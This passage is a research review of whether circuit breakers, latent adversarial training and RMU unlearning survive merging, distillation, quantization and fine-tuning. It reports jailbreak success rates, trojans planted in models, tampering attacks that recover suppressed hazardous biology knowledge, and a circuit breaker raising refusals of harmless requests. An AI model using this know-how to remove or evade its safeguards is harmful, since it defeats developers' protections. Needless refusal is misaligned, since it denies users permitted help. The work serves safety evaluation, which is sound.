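# Do Circuit Breakers, Latent Adversarial Training and Unlearning Survive Later Training and Deployment?

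## What happens to a model between safety training and release?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. When it processes text, each layer of the network computes lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Most safety training targets the model's outputs. Developers show the model good answers to dangerous questions, or reward it for refusing. Representation-level methods either use a training objective that concerns the activations or perturb the activations during training. Circuit breakers push activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its hidden layers. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest,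 and several versions do this by steering activations.

Researchers usually evaluate these methods on the model right after safety training. A production model tends to change several more times before release, and most of those changes alter the weights that the safety method set.

### The usual route

During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge. All later training is called post-training.

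Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions by training it to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be another model trained on human preferences, or a mechanical check such as a unit test for code. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on an enterprise model, training maximises the average of R(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref). Here R is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the second term is the penalty, which grows as the model π drifts from the reference copy π_ref. The penalty compares output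 probabilities, so it does not directly constrain activations.

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, usually by weighted averaging, with no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this works mainly because the models share a pretrained ancestor and have not moved far from it. For the simple average of two such models, the paper shows that the loss (the error on some task) exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss curves and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² is the squared distance between the parents' weights. This bound gives little assurance about safety. If one parent refuses dangerous requests and the other complies, the mean of their losses on refusal is halfway between the safe parent's loss and the unsafe parent's, and the bound allows the merged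 model's loss to be that high even when the parents' weights are very close.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In the simple form, the student does SFT on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Developers can round the weights after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. The served model is the final set of weights used to answer users.

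Few developers use every step, and the order varies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds three recurring training recipes among open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download): SFT followed by RL, distillation from a teacher model, and merging.

### Some published pipelines

Cohere's pipeline is unusual in having a named safety stage. The company first trains a general instruction-following model, then uses SFT to specialise six copies of it, one each for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual use, and general long-context work. It merges these six experts, trains six more from the merged model in the same areas using preference or reward-based methods, and merges those. The resulting model then goes through a "polishing" phase, which starts with SFT on the best of several sampled answers and then alternates between preference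 training and RL until human ratings stop improving.

After its own training, the first safety expert still goes through two merges, a second round of expert training and the polishing. The second goes through one merge and the polishing. Both merges are plain weighted averages. Staff chose the weights by manual search, and because the weights must sum to one, raising the code expert's weight leaves less for the others. Cohere found the effect of raising an expert's weight fairly intuitive, but the damage to the areas that lose weight was much harder to predict. Cohere trained the safety expert on ordinary SFT and preference data, but a circuit breaker added at the same stage would go through the same later steps.

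*Command A*, however, reports that the biggest gain in answering both safely and helpfully came during polishing, after all the merging. Safety training in a real pipeline can be spread over several stages, and a late stage may restore what an earlier one lost. Experiments that apply one safety method and then one later step don't test for this.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The flagship starts as five RL experts, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with admitting ignorance, but none for safety. The developers merge the experts in a few minutes, then run SFT on 330 billion tokens of data that mostly came from two other companies' models, so this stage is also a form of distillation. Finally, they quantize the model to 8 and 4 bits. Any safeguard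 in place before the merge would have to survive all three steps. The family has 23 quantized builds, any of which could be served to users. The developers compared the 8-bit and 4-bit builds with the 16-bit originals on instruction following, mathematics, coding and similar tests and found mostly small losses, but they included no safety benchmark.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces merging with distillation. DeepSeek trains separate specialists by SFT and then RL, in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. A single student then learns from more than ten of these teachers by on-policy distillation, minimising a weighted sum of its divergences from them, Σ wᵢ·KL(π_student‖π_teacher i). This objective matches output probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so a safeguard in one specialist's activations would reach the student only to the extent that it affected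 those probabilities. DeepSeek also simulates the 4-bit rounding during post-training for the expert layers, which hold much of the model's weight data. It samples responses for RL from weights already in 4-bit form, so that behaviour in training matches behaviour in deployment.

Microsoft trains MAI-Thinking-1 for safety near the end of its training. According to *ACLArena* (2026), the company fine-tunes the model on filtered outputs from specialist teachers, then runs a light RL stage to improve safety, reduce needless refusals, and adjust style. Some science and coding data stay in the mix to protect reasoning ability. A safeguard added in that last stage doesn't have to survive the distillation or the capability training, because both come earlier.

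Smaller projects often merge checkpoints as the last step. The pipeline in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) runs from SFT to preference training to merging. *EngGPT2* (2026) ends by merging the preference-trained checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint that preceded it. That merge moves the weights partway back to their values before preference training, which may weaken whatever safety that training added.

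Other developers can keep changing an open-weight model after its release. *ACLArena* also describes Rio 3.5 Open, which the city government of Rio de Janeiro released. Its developers merged two public models, one of them Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba had already deployed, and then trained the result by distillation from a stronger model.

### Three things that "survive" can mean

When a developer reports that the effects of a safety method survived a later step, this could mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the model still behaves safely on plain requests, so if someone asks directly for something dangerous, it declines or doesn't know the answer. A stronger claim is that the model still resists adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get around the safeguard. The strongest of the three is that the model resists relearning, meaning the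 suppressed capability does not return even when someone trains the model further.

A model that refuses most general harmful content can do worse on other safety tests. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* scores 0.976 out of 1 on refusing general harmful content and averages 0.918 on jailbreaks. Its jailbreak scores are lower for prompts that have it adopt a persona (0.740) and for one set of distilled jailbreaks (0.705). These scores probably overstate the model's safety, because the prompts were fixed and no attacker adapted to its replies. When the same model works as an agent and encounters malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, it fully refuses in one of 40 tasks (2.5%).

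An average score can hide this kind of shift between versions. K2-V2, the previous model from the same developers, has the same overall chat-safety score as its successor, 0.901. But K2-V2 scored 0.967 on jailbreaks, and its successor is less resistant to them while wrongly refusing far fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the change to any single step.

The gap is widest for relearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of keeping hazardous biology out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some models were trained on data with the subject filtered out. Others were trained on all the data and then given circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. On direct multiple-choice questions, the circuit-broken models showed slightly less knowledge of the subject than the filtered ones. Under adversarial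 prompting, circuit breakers held up better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, while filtering held up better on average against prompts optimised by an algorithm.

The team then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats. A company might do similar benign fine-tuning to adapt a model to its own documents. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the circuit-broken models rapidly recovered the hazardous knowledge, even with latent adversarial training added. Since the new data did not teach this knowledge, the most likely explanation is that it had been in the weights all along. Hiding a capability in this way is called suppression, as opposed to removal, after which the model would have to learn it again.

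The longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens and, by the team's own comparison, went further than the earlier tampering studies they reviewed. The final SFT stage of the K2-Horizon flagship used roughly a thousand times as many tokens. Token counts only roughly indicate how far weights move, and the two models differ enormously in size, but passing a test of a few hundred steps is still weak evidence that a safeguard would survive a stage that long.

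### Measuring what is left

Much of the evidence on unlearning and relearning comes from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions to cover material closely related to dangerous knowledge without including that knowledge itself. A typical biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes most efficiently. The benchmark is a proxy because a model with low accuracy on these questions presumably also lacks the related hazardous knowledge.

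To compare results across methods and later steps, it helps to have a single number for how much of a safety effect remains. The surviving share is

(untreated score − score after the later step) ÷ (untreated score − treated score).

A model might score 0.70 on WMDP before any safety training, 0.26 after unlearning, and 0.57 after the developer then fine-tunes it on ordinary data. Unlearning lowered the score by 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44, and 0.70 − 0.57 = 0.13 of that reduction remains after fine-tuning, so the surviving share is 0.13/0.44, or about 30%. The same formula works for refusal rates, where higher is better, because the signs cancel. For the reasons above, the share needs to be computed separately for plain requests, adversarial prompts and relearning.

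The surviving share is misleading when the treated model was already broken. A model that produces gibberish will score about 25% on WMDP, which looks like perfect unlearning. If fine-tuning on ordinary text restores its fluency, the score rises and the surviving share falls as if safety had collapsed, when the model has regained its general ability to answer questions. Conversely, a later step that breaks a working model makes the surviving share misleadingly high. This is a practical concern. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a well-known method for making safeguards resist tampering, out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it made models dysfluent and damaged unrelated abilities. A surviving share therefore needs a general-knowledge score beside it, such as MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects.

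Small effects also make the surviving share less precise. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the biology questions before any safeguard, which is 25 points above chance. A two-point fluctuation in the final score therefore changes the surviving share by eight percentage points.

WMDP tests recall of facts and gives little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. It also rewards test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. In the worked example, a fine-tuned model that had regained no biology knowledge but had learned to always pick the longest answer would score 0.46, and its surviving share would drop to 55%.

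Something like this may have happened in their own experiments. They trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. They guess that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. As a partial remedy, they built two stricter versions of the biology test. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on that version but above chance on the multiple-choice version.

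## How do circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and unlearning change a model?

The standard versions of all three methods date from 2024. Each combines a training objective on harmful text with another that keeps the model unchanged on ordinary text. The methods differ in what they do to the activations and in which weights they change. This section describes unlearning first because circuit breakers were developed from it.

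### Unlearning with RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with the WMDP questions. RMU uses a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should stay the same. The forget set for biology was research papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the one for cybersecurity was passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability. The retain set was WikiText. The team had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since similar text could reteach the model what it had unlearned.

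Before training, RMU draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed from then on. At one chosen layer, let h(t) be the activation at token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) the activation at the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The two losses are

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

and training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain. The first loss pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards one point, c·u, which carries no information about what the text was about. The layers above then have little to work with. The second loss penalises any drift on ordinary text. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, the team set α to 1,200, so even slight drift counted heavily.

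The number c sets the length, or norm, of the target. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction associated with being a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that the benefit came from the larger norm. The team then switched to a random direction and lost no performance. Their experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations that are much longer than usual. In Yi-34B, a larger chat model, the norms on hazardous biology text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology text stayed roughly the same, even though the harmless text wasn't used in the training.

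RMU changes few of a model's weights. In Zephyr-7B, the loss applies at layer 7, and training updates only the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 of the 32. MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately, and the team chose them because it believed they store a model's knowledge. These three MLPs hold about 7% of the model's weights. The team compared runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates, all very short by post-training standards.

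### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. People can trick a model into writing harmful text in countless ways, and training against each trick separately leaves gaps. The team instead tried to disrupt the internal states the model passes through while writing harmful text, whatever the prompt.

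Their circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which they generated with a language model that had no safeguards. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful. In models that already refuse well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a harmful request would mostly trigger a refusal rather than the process they wanted to disrupt. For these models, they removed the requests, kept the harmful replies, and added examples of refusals to the retain set.

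The rerouting loss compares directions, using the cosine of the angle between the new activation h and the original h₀:

L_reroute = ReLU( h·h₀ / (‖h‖‖h₀‖) )

The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss can't fall any further once the activations are at right angles. The retain loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text, much as in RMU.

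RMU trains the activations toward a specific target, while rerouting only trains them away from their original values. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss on their own data. Training failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss cut the average success rate of six attacks to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but it did more damage to conversation quality. The model scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 7.5 with rerouting.

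The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step t out of T, the total is

α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain

so the weights start at α for rerouting and 0 for retaining, and finish at α/2 each. The early steps are free to break things, and the later ones repair ordinary behaviour. The team used 150 steps with batches of 16 examples, and set α to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. One training run took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

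The losses apply at layers 10 and 20. Training changes the model through low-rank adapters (LoRA) in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Each adapter leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, so each matrix can change in only a few directions. The team found that training adapters was more stable than training the full weights and better preserved ordinary behaviour.

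To check whether the training had worked as intended, the researchers wrote the opening words of a harmful reply for the model and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. In Llama-3, the activations barely changed at layer 5, which is below both targeted layers. From layer 10, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations dropped sharply while the model was still processing the prepared opening. The norms often rose steeply too, although with another opening the rise was clear at layer 20 but not at layer 10. The rerouting loss doesn't depend on the norm, so circuit breakers may work partly as RMU does, by giving later layers activations whose size they can't process properly.

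The circuit breaker does not always activate so early. When the team disguised the key word in the opening given to Mistral, the cosines fell only slightly, and the norms in later layers rose after generation had begun. In such cases, the model starts the harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. These are only a few illustrative prompts, but they show that the safeguard depends on both the model detecting harmful text and the adapters then diverting the model's representations. Later training could damage either part. A developer could repeat the comparison after each later training stage to check whether the circuit breaker still activates.

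The team also trained small classifiers that monitor the model's activations and stop generation as soon as they detect harm, which leaves the weights unchanged. Averaged over five test settings, the better classifier cut attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attacks did not try to fool the classifier, so the 6.8% is probably too low. Later training of the model can't overwrite a separate classifier, but it can change the activations that the classifier relies on.

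### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among the model's hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into a lower part f, which turns an input x into activations, and an upper part g, which turns activations into an output. With θ for the weights and y for the desired output, the objective is

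min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation first holds the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation δᵢ in small steps to make the model's loss as high as possible, while keeping the size of δᵢ within the limit ε. The outer minimisation then updates the weights so that the model produces the desired output despite the perturbation. After training, the developer keeps only the new weights.

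Latent adversarial training (LAT) is attractive because a developer needn't find the input that sets off a failure. Many different inputs may lead to the same bad internal state, and a perturbation can reach that state directly. Casper and colleagues tested this with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They planted trojans in several models and then trained on clean data without using the triggers. LAT usually did better than adversarial training on inputs, but the results for text generation were mixed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of both methods entrenched the trojans. The results also depended on which layer was perturbed.

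This first version is untargeted: the adversary looks for any perturbation that makes the desired answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version for a range of harmful behaviours, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a specific bad answer. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless reply and a harmful reply. The adversary makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the weight update does the reverse with the perturbation still in place. A separate loss on ordinary conversations, with no perturbation, preserves general ability. For jailbreaks, the team perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer.

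On Llama-3-8B, the targeted and untargeted versions performed similarly in most tests. But the untargeted version did much worse against prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and against GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text to append to the request.

LAT can be added to other methods. To combine it with RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations one layer below RMU's layer, on forget-set text only. The perturbations are optimized to restore the model's ability to predict the hazardous text, and RMU's forget loss trains the model to move its activations to c·u despite them. The retain loss is unchanged. They described circuit breakers as concurrent work that LAT might improve, and O'Brien and colleagues later combined the two.

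### The starting effects

The original papers' results supply the "treated" and "untreated" scores from which a surviving share starts.

| Method and model | Safety measure | Before | After | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology accuracy | 63.7% | 31.2% | MMLU 58.1%, 57.1% |
| RMU, Yi-34B | WMDP biology accuracy | 75.3% | 30.7% | MMLU 72.6%, 70.6% |
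| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | WMDP biology accuracy | 74.8% | 34.0% | MMLU 68.2%, 67.1% |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | Mean success rate over ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | MT-Bench 7.60, 7.53 |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Mean success rate over ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | MT-Bench 8.05, 8.00 |
| Refusal training with LAT, Llama-3-8B | Prefilling success rate | 48.8% | 6.8% | MMLU 63.8%, 61.3% |

RMU damages knowledge close to its target, which isn't visible in overall MMLU scores. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Knowledge further from the target was preserved, and the chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) independently measured how hard it is to extract hazardous text from Zephyr-7B in open-ended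 writing, rather than through multiple-choice questions. RMU made extraction harder for biology and cybersecurity and left chemistry much the same. RMU is still a common baseline for new methods, including those in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *DETER* (2026).

Circuit breakers worked well against attacks not used in their training. Prefilling succeeded in 84.9% of cases on the original Llama-3 and 3.3% on the circuit-broken version. The most successful attack on the circuit-broken Mistral was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and it worked 23.3% of the time. Circuit breakers also raised Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the circuit breaker training data.

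LAT accounts for only part of the improvement in its row of the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with refusal training and with a simpler kind of adversarial training that perturbs only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. Refusal training alone reduced the prefilling success rate to 13.5%. The LAT row also isn't comparable with the circuit breaker rows, because the two teams used different automatic graders. Prefilling succeeded against the untreated Llama-3 48.8% of the time according to the LAT paper's main grader and 72.9% according to another grader the same team tried, so a surviving share means little unless the same grader scores all three versions of the model.

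### Why the effects might not last

RMU edits three layers of Zephyr-7B and leaves the MLPs in the other 29 unchanged. If MLPs store the knowledge, most of the hazardous knowledge is probably still in the model but cut off from usable input. Later training could then make it usable again just by returning the activations at layer 7 to roughly their old direction and norm, without teaching the model any biology.

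Circuit breakers change more of the model, 21 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, but the adapters confine the change to a few directions in each matrix, and the training is short. LAT has no such built-in limit. A developer can perturb layers throughout the network while training every weight, so the change could be broad. The location of a change is only a rough guide to how fragile it is, because even a small edit could last indefinitely if altering it would not lower the loss in later training.

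Later training on ordinary text may weaken the safety effect by repairing damage that the retain loss failed to prevent. The retain loss keeps the model's activations on ordinary text close to the original ones, which preserves general ability but also leaves much of the original computation intact. The match is imperfect, and RMU lowered the MMLU scores of the three models in the table by between one and two points. Fine-tuning on ordinary text can reduce its loss by repairing this damage. If the same weight changes caused both the damage and the safety effect, the repair will undo some of each. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain the recovery that O'Brien and colleagues found after training on WikiText.

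Another weakness is that RMU and circuit breakers evaluate their losses only at the current weights θ. To survive later training, a method would also need low loss at θ + Δ, for the changes Δ that such training is likely to make.

LAT comes closer because it trains the later layers to behave well when the activations reaching them shift by up to ε, and changing the weights of an early layer causes such shifts. LAT should therefore offer some protection against small changes to the early layers. It no longer protects the model when the shift is larger than ε or when further training changes the later layers themselves.

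### Suppression or removal

Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. Much of the evidence on post-training suggests that it suppresses abilities rather than removing them.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a minimal transformation on top, called a wrapper, which makes the capability appear to have changed. Further fine-tuning on a task that draws on the hidden capability revived it within a few gradient steps. The paper warns that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model on a seemingly unrelated task. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) works from a similar hypothesis, that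 post-training creates shallow circuits that suppress particular responses in particular contexts.

Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning in general, and a method that acts on activations might change a model more deeply. Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU does. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the right answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. GCG also failed to extract an answer to either of two test questions from the unlearned Yi-34B in 2,500 steps, though it needed fewer than 50 steps on the original model.

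Probes and adversarial prompts would both miss knowledge stored in the weights of a later layer that no longer receives usable input. A probe can read only what the model computes, and an adversarial prompt can use only the model's current weights. Further training can make this knowledge accessible again because it changes the weights that block the input.

The results from further training are less favourable to RMU, though some are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues applied an early version of RMU to a model, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. That text contains the relevant material, so the model might have learned it again. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on just two forget-set examples, which is a stronger test because two examples can't teach a whole subject. The models without LAT regained on average 74.7% of the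 accuracy they had lost, and those with LAT regained 59.9%. These figures are averaged over RMU and a second unlearning method, and correspond to surviving shares of about 25% and 40%. For RMU alone on cybersecurity, the reported scores give surviving shares of about 55% without LAT and 65% with it.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others, and the facts left out of retraining came back too. In most of the unlearned models, the knowledge also returned after benign retraining. The clearest sign of suppression is still the difference O'Brien and colleagues found between circuit-broken models and models trained on filtered data after fine-tuning on WikiText.

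LAT's advantage in relearning suggests that suppression and removal are matters of degree. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and say their results support this but don't confirm it. Suppression may be enough if a company serves a model through an interface and never trains it again, because a capability that no prompt can reach does little harm. The difference between suppression and removal starts to matter when someone changes the weights.

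### Why a dataset cannot carry the safeguard

Much safety training is easy for other teams to reuse. A company that fine-tunes a model can mix refusals or preference pairs into its own data and train on them with its usual code. Circuit breakers and RMU can't be reused this way, because the circuit breaker set is full of harmful replies and RMU's forget set is full of hazardous material. Ordinary next-token training on either set would teach the model to produce the text that the safeguard should block.

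LAT's examples are easier to reuse, because each pairs a harmful reply with a harmless one. They could serve for plain refusal training, but that training would omit LAT's adversary. In Llama-3-8B, the PAIR attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the full combination with LAT.

Applying any of the three methods properly requires the model's weights and access to its activations during training. RMU and circuit breakers also require a frozen copy of the model to supply the reference activations, and LAT requires gradients with respect to the activations for its inner search. A customer who fine-tunes a model by uploading text to a hosted service can't do any of this, although the provider could do it for them. So whoever runs the last training stage must also apply the safety method, or reapply it if it was used earlier.

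Repeating these methods after later training takes little compute at the scale of these experiments. Circuit breakers took 20 minutes, and every run in the targeted LAT paper finished within 12 hours. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, arguing that a company with a closed model can always unlearn immediately before serving it. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this, because they don't control how others train the model after release.

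Even a company that controls every step has to adjust the method before repeating it after fine-tuning. The frozen reference copy has to be the newly fine-tuned model, because the retain loss would pull activations back towards an older one and might erase what the fine-tuning taught. The company may also need to search for new settings, since these can differ between models. Li and colleagues used a target norm c of 6.5 and unlearning layer 7 for Zephyr-7B, but a norm of 300 and layer 15 for Yi-34B.

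## Do the effects survive further supervised fine-tuning?

The effects survive only in part, and how much depends heavily on the new data. Training on text similar to the forget set usually brings back most of what circuit breakers or RMU suppressed, sometimes within a few updates. After training on unrelated data, circuit breakers quickly lost their effect, while RMU kept most of its effect.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

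The most direct test of circuit breakers is the WikiText experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They applied the method at six layers spread across a 32-layer model, and in the LAT version an adversary perturbed the same six layers. They then fine-tuned at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ with 16 passages per update. Two runs updated every weight, and two trained only low-rank adapters. A company adapting a model of this size might well use similar settings. O'Brien and colleagues don't report the step by which the circuit breakers had lost their effect.

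The filtered models, whose scores didn't change under the same fine-tuning, had learned far less of the material to begin with. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the two filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. For the stricter filter, the team compiled 6,178 terms from papers on hazardous biology and dropped documents containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version added a classifier late in pretraining to keep documents that only looked dangerous.

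The same team also fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, after removing questions that their biology filter caught. On the stricter version of the WMDP test, the filtered model gained 2.0 points and the unfiltered model 2.1. Both gained about the same amount, so the cause is more likely practice with the format than new biology knowledge. Any fine-tuning set that includes exam questions could slightly lower the share of an effect that survives in the same way.

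Filtering can't replace circuit breakers, because the two protect against different failures. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because the prompt contained the information they hadn't learned in training. Filtered models with circuit breakers resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. They also resisted prompts with worked examples and perturbed activations better than models with filtering alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, because fine-tuning had removed the circuit breakers, the only one of the two defenses that covers information in the prompt.

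Filtering also did little to prevent harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. In 1.7-billion-parameter models, filtering toxic and harmful text out of the training data made it only slightly harder to fine-tune the models into complying with harmful requests. A developer who wants refusals to survive fine-tuning, and not just gaps in the model's knowledge, can't rely on this kind of filter.

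RMU did better on ordinary data in *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied it to two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a widely used general-purpose dataset. They tested the models on two benchmarks, TOFU, which covers invented authors whose biographies the models are taught beforehand, and FaithUn, which covers real people the models learned about in pretraining. The table gives the score on the facts to be forgotten at each stage, with the surviving share in brackets. The last column gives the score after deliberate retraining on a tenth of the forget set, tested on the rest.

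| Benchmark and model | Untreated | After RMU | After ordinary instructions | After a tenth of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 14.6 | 20.9 (92%) | 89.1 (4%) |
| FaithUn, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.9 | 0.0 | 14.3 (84%) | 52.6 (43%) |
| FaithUn, Qwen3-4B | 85.7 | 0.0 | 23.6 (72%) | 41.8 (51%) |

These are worst cases because the team tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the highest score. The FaithUn figures may also understate how well the unlearning survived, because the test is multiple-choice and a model that had forgotten the facts would still score above zero by guessing. Some of the rise from zero could therefore be a return to guessing.

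The TOFU row also shows that the good result on ordinary data is weak evidence of resistance to relearning. The forget set has only 40 question-answer pairs, and training on a tenth of them, at most four, brought back nearly all the rest.

Several differences could explain why RMU lasted here and circuit breakers did not in *Deep Ignorance*. The RMU model was fine-tuned on only a thousand instructions, and its target was a few dozen facts rather than a whole field of biology. The methods also differ, and neither team tested the other's. The experiments don't show which difference matters, so it is too early to conclude that RMU is more durable.

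RMU's effects may persist partly because the treated model learns less from any new data. After fine-tuning on news classification, the RMU models of Li, Tao and colleagues reached 78% to 82% accuracy, against 87% to 88% for the untreated models. On mathematical word problems, Qwen3-4B reached 71% to 76% after RMU and 83% without it. A developer who applies RMU before the main fine-tuning stage could keep the safeguard but end up with a worse product.

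Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals while leaving its internal detection of harmful text intact. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports tests on Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, using prompts in which a harmful reply is already under way. Fine-tuning on Alpaca quickly undid an output-based method that trains models to refuse at that point. But a probe reading the hidden activations still detected harmful text and produced refusals in more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. If circuit breakers behave the same way, fine-tuning probably weakens the adapters that divert the activations but not the detection of harm. That would favour separate classifiers that read the activations, though nobody seems to have tested this on a circuit-broken model.

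### Fine-tuning intended to undo the safeguard

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method used up to 1,600 passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from WikiText. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, which included perturbing activations, pruning and several forms of fine-tuning. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.70 on WMDP biology and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

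| Method | WMDP after unlearning | After the strongest tampering | Surviving share | MT-Bench before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 0.26 | 0.66 | 9% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 30% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.64 | 16% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.65 | 12% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.64 | 15% | 7.8 |
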